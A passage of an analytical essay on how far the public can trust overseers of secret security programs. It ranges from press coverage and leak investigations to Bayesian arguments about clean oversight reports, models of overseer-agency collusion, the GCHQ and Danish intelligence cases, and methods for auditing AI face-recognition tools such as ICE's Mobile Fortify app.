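Bennett, Regina Lawrence and Steven Livingston (2006) applied the theory to Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers photographed themselves abusing detainees. CBS held the pictures for two weeks at the Pentagon's request, then broadcast them in April 2004 after learning that Hersh was about to publish the story in the *New Yorker*. The administration blamed a few low-ranking soldiers, and at first few Democrats argued that the abuse resulted from official policy.

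The three researchers found that about four-fifths of the *Washington Post*'s news articles on the scandal in the first eight months of 2004 labeled what happened primarily as "abuse," while about 3 percent used "torture." They argue that reporters had evidence pointing to a policy of torture but did not develop that story because few powerful officials were making the argument. Editors may also have avoided the word because torture is a crime with a legal definition and nobody had yet proved it in court. That is a reasonable explanation for the label, but it doesn't explain as well why reporters gave the larger question about policy so little sustained attention.

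Critics of indexing mainly say it underrates journalists' independence. Scott Althaus (2003) read full transcripts of television news from the 1990–91 Gulf crisis and found that journalists often raised criticisms themselves or looked for them outside the official debate in Washington. Studies that use summaries of the news can miss this. Hayes and Guardino's results also only partly fit the theory, because the networks regularly reported foreign officials' opposition to the Iraq war, especially from France and Iraq.

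When coverage and official criticism rise together, it is also hard to tell whether journalists are following politicians, politicians are reacting to the news, or both are responding to events. Hersh's 1974 story created much of the official disagreement that later coverage reported.

The critics are right that indexing is a tendency with many exceptions, but it is probably strongest for secret programs. Reporters can see a battlefield or a flood for themselves, but they usually learn about a secret program from an official who objects to it. The wiretapping story depended on such officials, who were still insiders even though they held less senior posts than the politicians Bennett studied. Before the Iraq war, reporters at the newspaper company Knight Ridder found serious doubts about the weapons claims by talking to intelligence officers well below the top. The press may never learn of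 a program that no insider objects to, so a lack of critical stories is weak evidence that a secret program is sound.

### The Signal chat

Occasionally a secret reaches a journalist by accident. In March 2025, Mike Waltz, Trump's national security adviser, added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a group chat on the messaging app Signal, apparently by mistake. The group was discussing air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. About two hours before the first bombs fell, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the launch times and aircraft types in the chat.

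Goldberg published the story on March 24, after the strikes, and left out the operational details. Officials then denied that anyone had shared war plans or classified information. The magazine asked several agencies whether they objected to publishing the messages. Two days after the first story, it printed almost all of them, withholding a CIA officer's name at the CIA's request. The denials had made it harder for officials to argue for secrecy, and readers could now check those denials against the text.

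The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's acting inspector general, Steven Stebbins, to investigate. Stebbins opened a review in early April and published the results in December. He found that Hegseth had broken department rules by using a personal phone and an unapproved app for official business, and had put the mission and the pilots at risk. The information matched a military email marked secret, although Hegseth had the authority to declassify it. Hegseth declined an interview and gave only a written statement.

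Stebbins also had to rely on *The Atlantic*'s version of the chat, because the Pentagon could supply only part of it and some messages had been automatically deleted. The inquiry therefore depended on the press for evidence as well as for its starting point. But the inspector general could obtain the military email and compare it with the messages, which no journalist had the power to do. Support from both parties also helped. If the committee's Republican chairman had opposed the inquiry, it might have failed, as the proposed wiretapping investigation did.

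### Access to buildings

Since October 2025, the Pentagon has made it harder for reporters to find such stories inside the building. It asked journalists with press badges to acknowledge that it could treat them as security risks for soliciting information that officials had not approved for release, even if unclassified. Asking for unapproved information is most of what an investigative reporter does, so it is not surprising that nearly every major news organization, including Fox News, refused to sign. Dozens of reporters handed in their badges.

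The *Times* sued in December 2025. A district judge blocked a rule requiring reporters to have an escort whenever they are in the Pentagon, but a divided appeals panel paused the order, according to Law360's *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule*. Singh (2026) reports in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* that the July 16 decision is interim and that the court has expedited the appeal.

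A military headquarters has good reasons to control who walks its halls, and a press badge never gave anyone access to classified rooms. But the escort rule will mostly discourage the informal contacts that help reporters confirm a tip, because an officer who talks to a reporter in front of an escort has in effect told the Pentagon about the conversation.

The White House went further in September 2026 and barred several major news organizations. *In ‘Fake News’ Ban Hearing, Trump Is His Own DOJ’s Worst Enemy* (Roberts, 2026) describes an October hearing in CNN's lawsuit over the ban. The government's lawyers argued the case was about national security, while Trump had said it was about "bad stories." A court has grounds to doubt a security claim when the official who made the decision gives a different reason than his lawyers do.

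### The search of a reporter's home

Leak investigations threaten reporting more directly, because they can expose sources. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew rules that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing journalists' records in such cases, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). She promised to use this power only as a last resort.

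On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, who covers the federal government for the *Washington Post*. They took her phone, two laptops, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. The FBI was investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor accused of giving her top-secret material, but the devices also held information about many people who had nothing to do with the case. Natanson had more than 1,200 confidential sources at over 120 agencies and offices. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* records her statement that they went silent after the search.

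The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 generally bars officials from searching for a journalist's work materials unless they suspect the journalist of a crime. It favors subpoenas, which a journalist can challenge before handing anything over. The government's warrant application did not mention the act. William Porter, the magistrate judge who had approved a narrowed version of the warrant, said he might have refused it altogether if he had known the act applied.

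The Justice Department wanted a "filter team" of its own staff to sort the files and pass the relevant ones to the investigators. In February, Porter ruled that the court would do the sorting, since letting the government search the files would leave its "fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse." Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the ruling in May in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He noted that the files might include only a handful of relevant documents among more than a thousand irrelevant ones.

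The government's best argument was that a judge might not recognize classified material. If Natanson had emailed her editor a few lines from an unnamed source, only an expert might know that the lines were classified. Trenga answered that the government could give the court search terms, confidentially if necessary. Search terms should catch most of the material, though they might miss a close paraphrase. The risk seems worth taking, because a search by the executive branch would show it the names of hundreds of its employees who had talked to a reporter.

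Other leak cases have ended similarly. In June 2026, the Justice Department withdrew grand jury subpoenas to reporters at two newspapers after they challenged them, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ backtracks on exceedingly rare move against journalists* (2026). In another investigation, prosecutors got an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over journalists' communications after an article about a top-secret military operation. The order covered 18 months, during which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories. Kunzelman's *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* (2026) reports that on November 10 a federal appeals court unanimously found the order far too broad and told the trial judge to narrow it.

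The appeals court refused LinkedIn's request to cancel the order entirely, although some headlines announced that it had blocked the search of the journalists' records. The government can still seek messages connected with the leak it is investigating. In Natanson's case, too, the court will give investigators whatever falls within the warrant. These rulings protect sources whom the government might otherwise discover by chance while pursuing someone else, but they offer much less protection to the person it is looking for.

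That person may be easy to find without a reporter's help. The FBI arrested Perez-Lugones six days before it searched Natanson's home, after finding five instances in which he had opened classified information that later appeared in her articles. The access records that let an auditor check who has searched a surveillance database also let an agency check who has read a leaked report, even if the journalist never names the source.

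## Judging how far to trust an overseer that finds nothing wrong

When nobody leaks a secret program, the public has only the overseers' word for how the agency behaved. An overseer that reports no serious wrongdoing may be right, but it may also have missed abuse, or found it and kept quiet. Both failures are more likely when the overseer defers to the agency, accepting its account without testing it.

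### What a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much the overseer's quality matters. Suppose 20 percent of secret programs involve serious abuse, and a strong overseer detects 60 percent of that abuse and discloses 90 percent of what it detects. It then exposes 54 percent of the abuse. Assume for now that it never raises a false alarm.

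Out of 1,000 programs, 200 are abusive. The strong overseer exposes 108 of these and gives clean reports to the other 92 and to the 800 sound programs. So 92 of its 892 clean reports are mistaken, and a clean report lowers the chance that a program is abusive from 20 percent to about 10 percent.

A weak overseer that detects 30 percent of abuse and discloses 40 percent of what it detects exposes only 24 of the 200 abusive programs. Of the 976 programs it reports as clean, the other 176, or about 18 percent, are abusive. That is close to the 20 percent rate among all 1,000 programs, so readers would know almost as much about those 976 if the overseer had published nothing.

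In general, if *p* is the starting chance of abuse, *d* the detection rate and *r* the disclosure rate, the chance of abuse after a clean report is *p*(1 − *dr*) ÷ (1 − *pdr*). Because the two rates multiply, improving one achieves little while the other stays low. If the weak overseer disclosed 90 percent of what it found but still detected only 30 percent of abuses, the chance of abuse after a clean report would be 15 percent. The starting chance also matters, so two sensible people can draw different conclusions from the same report. Someone who thinks half of all secret programs are abusive should still put the chance at 32 percent after a clean report from the strong overseer.

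Nobody knows how often overseers miss abuses or fail to disclose them, but past scandals give some clues. When an abuse comes out by another route, people can ask whether the overseer already knew. The Senate Intelligence Committee knew about the NSA's phone-records program but failed to disclose it to the public. It also failed to detect the full extent of a CIA bulk collection program, which it learned only when it saw PCLOB's classified work. This method probably makes overseers look better than they are, because the best-hidden abuses never come out.

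### Why overseers defer

Some causes of deference mainly make an overseer less likely to detect problems. An overseer gets most of its information from the agency, so it tends to hear what the agency wants to tell it. It may also lack the expertise to ask a good follow-up question. Legislators win few votes for work that voters can't see, so they have good reason to spend their time on something else.

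Other causes mainly reduce disclosure. Members of the president's party may not want to embarrass the administration, even if nobody chose them for their loyalty. Staff who came from the agency, or hope to work there later, have personal reasons to stay on good terms with it. An overseer that officials briefed at the start will also share the blame if the program becomes a scandal, because people will ask why it didn't object. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, reports in *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (2019) that after Snowden's leak, the public's anger over the phone records at first surprised insiders, who thought oversight had worked as designed.

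Addressing one of these causes can make another worse. For example, fuller briefings reduce an overseer's ignorance but increase its share of the blame, unless it records its objections at the time, as Senator Rockefeller did over warrantless surveillance.

The evidence on party loyalty is mixed. Corey (2014), in *Crossing the Rubicon*, a master's thesis that defends the Senate committee's work, found only a modest rise in partisanship among its members and slightly more divided votes. The thesis predates the House committee's 2018 fight over the Nunes memo. CNAS suggested that each party's House leader should have to approve the other party's choice to lead its side of the committee. That would keep out the fiercest partisans, but it might also keep out the members most willing to challenge an agency.

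### Zegart's evidence on Congress

Ten years after the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress was responsible for much of its own weakness in overseeing intelligence. She spoke to more than 80 current and former officials, legislators and staff members, and nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also compared the intelligence committees with other committees.

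| Measure | Intelligence committee | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearings in the House, 2005 | 23 | 104 at Foreign Affairs |
| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | 118 at Foreign Relations |
| Senators who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | 30% at Armed Services |
| House members who served ten years or more | 5% | 32% at Armed Services |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Up 59% at Armed Services |

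The figures on experience and staff are better evidence than those on hearings and bills. Zegart acknowledges that counting hearings misses phone calls and other informal work, and that an agency may drop a bad idea because it fears a hearing. Few bills concern intelligence, so the number a committee considers is a poor measure of its diligence.

Members also start with little knowledge. Only 2 of the 535 members of the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while typically at least a third of the armed services committees' members had military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term. The GAO's auditors could have helped, but the agencies and the Justice Department had long resisted GAO audits of the CIA, and only 73 of the GAO's staff had the clearances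 needed for the most sensitive material.

Zegart explains these gaps by what members need for reelection. A senator from Iowa has to learn about farming because farmers are organized and vote. No state has a comparable bloc of intelligence voters, and members can't describe their secret work to the voters they have. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, observed that no member "ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by sitting on the committee. Zegart thinks reelection also explains the limits on committee service better than the usual account, that they stop agencies from winning members over. Congress never imposed such limits on the armed services committees, which face the same danger. The limits on intelligence committee service let members move on to committees that could do more for their districts.

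Congress's power over money is also weaker than it looks. The intelligence committees authorize programs, but the appropriations committees provide the funds, and an agency turned down by the first can quietly appeal to the second. In fiscal year 2010, the Senate subcommittee that handled intelligence spending had seven professional staff for a $636 billion defense budget. Senator Kit Bond said it usually took "about twenty minutes" to go through the intelligence bill. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice, with support from both parties, to cancel a satellite program whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and which could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriators kept funding it. The Senate voted 73 to 24 against giving the intelligence committee control of the money.

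Zegart concludes that oversight would not improve much even if the executive told Congress everything, because what members learn from a briefing depends on the questions they ask. This argument is persuasive about waste and poor management but less so about hidden abuse, since even an expert can't ask about a compartment nobody has mentioned.

### When committees hold hearings

In *Congress in the Administrative State* (2017), the legal scholar Brian Feinstein studied which problems across the whole government lead to hearings. He collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies, which he called "infractions," from 1991 to 2012. They came from inspectors general's reports, the GAO's lists of management problems, and editorials in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. For each one, he checked whether a committee held a hearing within a year and whether the problem reappeared the following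 year. Committees held 5,202 oversight hearings in the period.

His explanation is that a committee can embarrass an agency, but only the full chamber can pass a law to punish it, so a committee whose views differ from the chamber's may avoid holding a hearing. For instance, a committee full of farm-state members might not expose trouble in a farm program if the chamber could respond by cutting the program.

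The results fit this explanation fairly well. A hearing was 10.6 percent more likely when the committee's politics were relatively close to the chamber's than when they were relatively far apart. Hearings were also more likely when the agency's politics differed from the chamber's. There was little sign that committees simply pursue agencies they disagree with. If anything, hearings were more likely when the committee and agency were politically close, though that result was statistically clear in only one of four versions of the analysis.

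Hearings seem to reduce repeat infractions. Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not, or about 47 fewer repeated problems a year. But committees don't choose their subjects at random, and they may favor problems an agency was about to fix anyway.

The effect is probably smaller for secret programs. Brian Feinstein drew on published criticism, so his data could not include abuses that no public report or editorial mentioned. The threat of a new law is also weaker if most members of the chamber are not allowed to know why they should pass it.

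He recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one unrepresentative committee can't protect it. This works for the right to investigate, because any one committee can then expose a problem. It is compatible with Zegart's finding that agencies exploit divided authority, which concerns control of the money. When committees share that control, an agency can look for whichever one will approve its funding.

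### Why an opponent's clean report tells outsiders more

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that advice from someone biased can be worth more than advice from someone neutral. Advice is useful only if it can change a decision. Suppose a president is inclined to approve a covert operation and consults an adviser who nearly always likes such operations. If the adviser approves, the president goes ahead. If even this adviser objects, something must be badly wrong, and the president stops. A neutral adviser objects more often, sometimes over minor flaws, so the objection may be too weak to change the president's mind.

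The argument for biased advice doesn't assume that it is easier to get or more pleasant to hear. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy, where leaders who will have to answer for a mistake particularly need a warning beforehand.

A clean report is more surprising, and so better evidence, when it comes from an opponent of the agency than when it comes from an ally. This example again assumes a 20 percent starting chance of abuse, with invented rates for the two overseers. The ally gives clean reports to 95 percent of sound programs and 70 percent of abusive ones, so its clean report lowers the chance of abuse only to about 16 percent. The opponent gives clean reports to 60 percent of sound programs and 10 percent of abusive ones, so its clean report lowers the chance to 4 percent. An accusation is better evidence when it comes from the ally,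 because it raises the chance of abuse to 60 percent, while an accusation from the opponent raises it only to 36 percent.

When a committee clears an agency, readers should check whether the agency's harshest critic on the committee signed the finding, and whether that critic had seen the evidence. A member of the opposition party is not necessarily a critic of the agency. Leaders of both parties supported the phone-records program, so a bipartisan endorsement of it gave the public less information than it seemed to.

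An overseer's bias is useful only up to a point. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first stop consulting the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but eventually stops consulting the informed one. An overseer that would condemn an agency whatever it found is similarly useless, because everyone already knows what it will report.

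### How an overseer and an agency can collude

The economist Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. In oversight, the public is the principal, the agency is the agent, and the overseer is the supervisor.

In one of his examples, a factory owner can't tell how many pieces a worker has spoiled, so an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number. If the owner can see every payment anyone makes, the worker's pay can depend on the report while the engineer gets a fixed wage and so has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer underreports the faults and they share the benefit. Here the reports become worthless, and the owner would do better without an engineer.

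Secret rewards are seldom cash, because cash is too easy to trace. Tirole mentions defense contractors that hire the officials who used to deal with them. A contractor can always say it hired the official for talent, and this may be true. Such bargains are unspoken, so they depend on trust, which grows when the same people deal with each other for years.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that a supervisor can agree not to look. This lowers the detection rate, whereas hiding a finding lowers the disclosure rate. They show that the principal can sometimes ignore agreements not to look, if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. Reviewing a secret program rarely takes little effort, so the public probably can't ignore such agreements.

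The model implies that an overseer's salary should not depend on what it finds, so that reporting an abuse does not reduce its pay. If the agency can offer a good job later, overseers also need a waiting period before they may work for the agency or its contractors. Paying a bonus for each violation would counter the temptation to hide abuse but create a temptation to invent it. Tirole notes that a supervisor's pay can depend on results the principal eventually sees. For overseers, the nearest equivalent is to base promotions partly on how accurate their old reports prove to be when files are opened.

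Tirole also favors short relationships, and cites France's elite civil servants, whose mobility makes them less dependent on any one organization. But Zegart's figures show that short service limits expertise. Moving inspectors between agencies every few years, while keeping them in oversight, would break their personal ties and preserve most of their skill.

Rival overseers help because an agency would have to win over all of them. Outsiders, such as consultants, have few ties to the agency but often see less of its information. Tirole doesn't think extra overseers solve the problem, since a special police force that checks the police raises the question "Who will take care of the caretakers?", which is Sagar's dilemma again. Tirole's evidence that collusion is common is mostly casual observation and sociologists' studies of French offices and factories, so the model is better at showing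 how collusion could happen than how often it does.

### The clearance of GCHQ

In June 2013 newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA obtained private communications from American internet companies through a program called PRISM. Some stories alleged that GCHQ, Britain's electronic eavesdropping agency, had used PRISM to get around British law. The Intelligence and Security Committee gave an official answer on July 17 in its *Statement on GCHQ’s Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme* (2013).

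The committee obtained lists of the people in Britain or of British nationality whom GCHQ had monitored with American help, along with the email addresses and other identifiers involved, and the warrants. It also read intelligence reports of its own choosing and questioned GCHQ's director. It concluded that, "from the evidence we have seen," the allegation was unfounded, because a minister had already signed a warrant in every case where GCHQ asked the Americans for information. The government announced in a press release, *Foreign Secretary responds to Intelligence and Security Committee statement on GCHQ*, that the committee had "cleared GCHQ of the allegations of illegal activity."

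Liberty and other campaign groups took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about covert surveillance. The tribunal's *Order* (2015) declared that the rules for receiving such material from the Americans had violated the right to privacy or to free expression, but now complied. According to Bernal's case note, *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years. The arrangement had been unlawful until December 2014, when disclosures revealed the rules governing it.

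The two conclusions are compatible. The committee asked whether GCHQ had evaded British law to read people's messages, and the tribunal did not find that it had. The tribunal objected that the public could not know enough about the rules, which is close to Thompson's complaint about secret policies. The committee had noticed part of this problem, writing that some of the legislation was "in general terms" and that it would examine whether the law remained adequate. People who heard only that the committee had cleared GCHQ would have missed that reservation.

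The ruling changed less than the headlines suggested. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, calls it a "hollow victory," and it left the intelligence sharing in place. Still, the case shows why readers of a clean report need to know what the overseer checked. An overseer may be very good at detecting one kind of wrongdoing, but its report is no evidence about kinds it did not look for.

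### The Danish accusations

Denmark's intelligence oversight board was not at all deferential, but a later inquiry rejected its main accusations. In November 2019 one or more whistleblowers gave the board a large amount of material about the Defence Intelligence Service (FE). The board had supervised FE since 2014 but had not known of the material and had no way to obtain it.

In August 2020 the board, Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne (2020), publicly accused FE of repeatedly withholding crucial information from it and giving it false information. It said there was a risk that FE's systems could unlawfully collect Danes' communications, and that the material indicated FE had passed on a significant amount of information about Danish citizens before 2014. It also accused FE's leaders of failing to follow up signs of espionage. The board published few details, and the media linked the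 accusations to FE's cooperation with the NSA in tapping cables. Five people, including FE's chief, Lars Findsen, were soon suspended.

The government appointed a commission of three judges, which reported in December 2021. The FE Commission (2021) had all the board's material and obtained much more from FE and the defense ministry. It also questioned witnesses, which the board had no power to do. It unanimously found no basis for thinking that FE had generally collected or passed on Danes' information illegally, or that FE had misled the board. It upheld only part of one minor accusation, that an FE employee had improperly told a colleague about a member of the board's staff.

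The commission is more likely to be right, because it had more evidence and could question the people involved. Its finding also embarrassed a government whose officials were under suspension over the accusations, which makes it more believable for the reason Calvert gave. But the full reports of both bodies are secret, so outsiders can't compare them. The commission's published summary contains no separate finding on the espionage claim. Some of the board's statements may also have been true, since a system can carry a risk of unlawful collection even if people haven't generally used it that way.

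The case also shows how assuming no false alarms can mislead. Suppose the strong overseer in the earlier example wrongly accuses 10 percent of sound programs. It would then accuse 108 abusive programs and 80 sound ones, so only 57 percent of its accusations would be correct. The share of its clean reports that are mistaken would rise only from 10 percent to about 11 percent, so false alarms mainly damage people's trust in accusations.

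Findings that are later rejected can also damage the overseer. In its annual report for 2022, the Danish oversight board (TET) wrote that the commission's report had limited its checks on how FE collected and shared raw data. The same year, the Danish human rights institute (Institut for Menneskerettigheder) noted that experts had often called the board toothless. By early 2025 the government was consulting on a bill to strengthen the board, and IT-Politisk Forening, a Danish digital policy group, responded in *Høringssvar vedr. ændring af lov om Forsvarets Efterretningstjeneste (FE)* (2025). The power to question witnesses, which the board requested in 2020, would be a sensible part of any reform. It might have helped the board catch a mistake before five people were suspended, or gather evidence strong enough to withstand the commission's scrutiny.

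### Signs of deference

Outsiders can't measure detection and disclosure directly, but they can look for signs of deference. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, and the last column lists what would help distinguish it from deference.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the evidence came from the agency | Nobody else has it | Whether the overseer chose the files and heard from critics |
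| The report answers a narrower question than the public asked | The law limits the overseer's remit, or it took the gravest charge first | Whether it later examines the rest |
| The overseer never reports a refusal | The agency handed over everything | Whether the report lists what the overseer requested |
| It holds few hearings | Private calls settle problems early | Whether it can point to plans the agency changed |
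| Members switch sides when the presidency changes hands | The new president changed the policy | Whether any member ever breaks with the party |
| It learns of abuses from the press | Officials hid them well | Whether it then finds out why nobody told it |
| It defends the agency as soon as a story appears | It had already examined the program | Whether dated records show that it had |
| Its staff leave to work for the agency or its contractors | Few other employers need their skills | Whether tough inspectors get these jobs as often as lenient ones |

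The last check is the hardest for outsiders to make, because they seldom know where staff go after leaving or how strict those staff were. A legislature could help by requiring departing staff to register their new jobs for several years, and by publishing the totals next to the number of critical findings each office made.

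## Auditing AI used in surveillance, policing and military targeting

An overseer that doubts an agency's account of a decision can question the officials who made the decision, but if they relied on artificial intelligence (AI), they may not know why the software produced its answer. Overseers will often face this problem because security agencies now use AI to match faces, sort tips, summarize intelligence and suggest targets.

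### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the problem the "double black box." One box is the secrecy around national security decisions. The other is the AI system, because its users and even its programmers often can't see how it reached a recommendation. Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, in which Deeks summarizes her 2025 book, gives the example of Pentagon software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. An analyst can see which truck the software picked out but may not be able to tell why.

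A clearance can, in principle, get an overseer past the secrecy, but it doesn't make a neural network easier to understand. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, writes that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data that trained a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Patel adds that legislators may not know that AI helped write an intelligence report, and so may not know which failures to ask about.

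Deeks mostly wants to strengthen the existing overseers. She wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the one for covert action. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports from a lecture by Deeks that the president would have to approve the riskiest uses. Agencies would have to tell Congress how they use AI, and a joint committee with permanent staff would supply the expertise that most members lack. Deeks also looks to US allies, state governments and technology companies for oversight, since they sometimes see secret work and have something the executive branch needs.

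Faiza Patel, who co-directs the Brennan Center's national security program, accepts the diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. A president can report covert actions one at a time, whereas a battlefield AI system may run all day and produce a stream of results. Congress would have to decide which results it wants reported, and its members and staff may not be able to evaluate them. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain agencies that are their customers.

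The objection about covert action is a good one, but Congress could answer it by choosing the right events to trigger a report. An agency could report when it first uses a system, puts it to a new purpose or makes a major update, and whenever an error contributes to a death or a wrongful detention. It could report routine results as an annual total.

The evidence on companies is mixed. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic objected in February 2026 when the Pentagon rejected safeguards it had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. The public learned something about the Pentagon's aims from the dispute, but the Pentagon could respond to a company's resistance by changing suppliers.

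Patel's own proposals rely more on publication. An October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year, and Patel suggested publishing unclassified summaries of those lists. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, so Congress would have to put the requirement into law.

Neither writer says much about how an overseer would test a particular system. Auditors can count a system's mistakes without being able to explain each one, just as doctors can measure whether a drug works without fully understanding how. The opacity of AI is therefore less of an obstacle to testing than it might seem.

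### The order of an audit

An audit should start with a complete list of the agency's AI systems, because auditors can't test a system they don't know about. The agency will usually supply a list, which the auditors should check against its contracts, the apps on its staff's phones and press reports. They also need to ask about older software, since a vendor can add AI to it in an update.

For each system, the agency should state in writing what decision the output is for and which law permits it. If the agency states that a face match is only a lead, for example, an officer needs other evidence before acting on it, and an arrest based on the match alone would break the agency's own rule.

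The auditors then record which model was running on a given date, with which settings and database. An error rate measured for that combination may change if any part of it changes. The logs should show each input and output, who saw the output and what that person did next.

With the logs, the auditors can measure errors for each group of people and check whether human reviewers ever overrule the system. If reviewers accept 9,990 of 10,000 matches, either the software is excellent or the reviewers are approving whatever it produces. The auditors can find out which by planting matches they know to be wrong. If reviewers accept 80 of 100 planted errors, human review stops only a fifth of such mistakes.

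Finally, the auditors follow a sample of people to see whether officers questioned, detained or deported them, whether anyone was hurt, and whether the mistakes were corrected.

No overseer is well equipped for the whole job.

| Step | Who is best placed to do it | What they usually lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the systems | The legislature's auditor, such as the GAO | Knowledge of secret systems and unofficial uses |
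| Establish purpose and legal basis | An expert board such as PCLOB, or a committee's lawyers | Knowledge of how officers use the tool in the field |
| Fix the model version | The inspector general, who can subpoena the vendor | Engineers who can confirm what was running |
| Obtain the logs | The inspector general | Database access that the agency can't revoke |
| Measure errors by group | A government testing laboratory or a cleared auditor | Images from the field, and proof of who the people were |
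| Test human review | The inspector general | Staff who can design an experiment |
| Trace outcomes | The inspector general, with help from journalists and defense lawyers | Power to compensate anyone; outsiders also lack the logs |

Inspectors general appear most often in the table because they already have investigators inside the agency. A few engineers and a statistician would supply most of what they lack, and they could borrow these specialists from a government laboratory if they can't hire them.

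### What an average error rate can hide

Suppose police run 200,000 face searches. Even if the software wrongly matches the person in 0.1 percent of them, it will misidentify 200 people. If reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, police will act on the other 160.

Now suppose that 10,000 of the searches involve people from one ethnic group, for whom the false-match rate is 1 percent, ten times the average. That group accounts for 5 percent of the searches and 100 of the 200 false matches. The rate for everyone else is 100 in 190,000, or about 0.05 percent. The overall rate is still 0.1 percent, but a search involving someone in the group is 19 times as likely to produce a false match as a search involving anyone else.

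Differences of this size occur in practice. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face-recognition algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others.

A random sample of all the searches could easily miss the problem. If auditors draw 3,000 of the 200,000 searches, only about 150 will involve the smaller group. At an error rate of 1 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that those 150 contain no mistakes. The auditors should sample each group separately. They would need about 3,000 error-free searches from a group to be reasonably sure that its false-match rate is below 0.1 percent.

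The auditors must also find out who each person really was. Fingerprints or documents may settle this for people the police detained, but there may be no such record for people the police let go. The auditors should therefore report how many cases they couldn't resolve.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people by scanning their faces or photographing their fingerprints. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed it, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it on city streets. The news site 404 Media revealed the app on June 26, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The site's evidence included a leaked email telling ICE officers to use the tool "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know."

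The Department of Homeland Security first listed the app in its public AI inventory seven months later, in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that both agencies had been using it since May 2025. The inventory is annual, so the department may not have missed a deadline, but an overseer who relied on it would have learned of the app months after 404 Media's readers did.

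The app's purpose is also in dispute. Ban the Cams, an anti-surveillance group, argues in *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026) that the app produces leads and cannot positively identify anyone. But 404 Media reported that, by Representative Bennie Thompson's account, ICE officials told him they regarded a match as "definitive" and thought an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. If that is how officers behave, human review of the app's results is worth very little.

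Outsiders know hardly anything about the error rate. 404 Media reported one case in which the app gave two different wrong names for the same woman, which shows that mistakes happen but not how often. False matches become more likely as a database grows, and the app draws on 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If software confused two strangers once in a billion comparisons, a search of 1.2 billion images would still produce 1.2 false matches on average. The app may not search every image, and many of the images presumably show the same people. Even so, a test on a small database would make the app look more accurate than it is.

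FedScoop found that ICE was using the app before finishing several of the safeguards that White House rules require for "high-impact" AI. The agency had not completed an impact assessment or a way of monitoring harm, and it had no adequate fail-safe or appeal process for people who thought the app was wrong. The rules gave agencies until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements or stop using such systems. An auditor could easily check compliance by looking at whether the required documents existed by the deadline.

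The department exempted 46 other uses that the rules presume to be high-impact. In most cases it argued that the software only supports a human decision and isn't the "principal basis" for it. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps officers extract addresses and other details from records so they can find people to arrest. The exemption may be reasonable for some tools, but it depends on how much officers rely on the output, which nobody outside the department has tested. If officers nearly always follow a tool's output, it is in practice the principal basis for their decisions.

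The GAO found that the DHS inventory contained the required information, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports. But the entries include little about how well the immigration tools work, so a department can fill in every field without telling the public whether its software is accurate.

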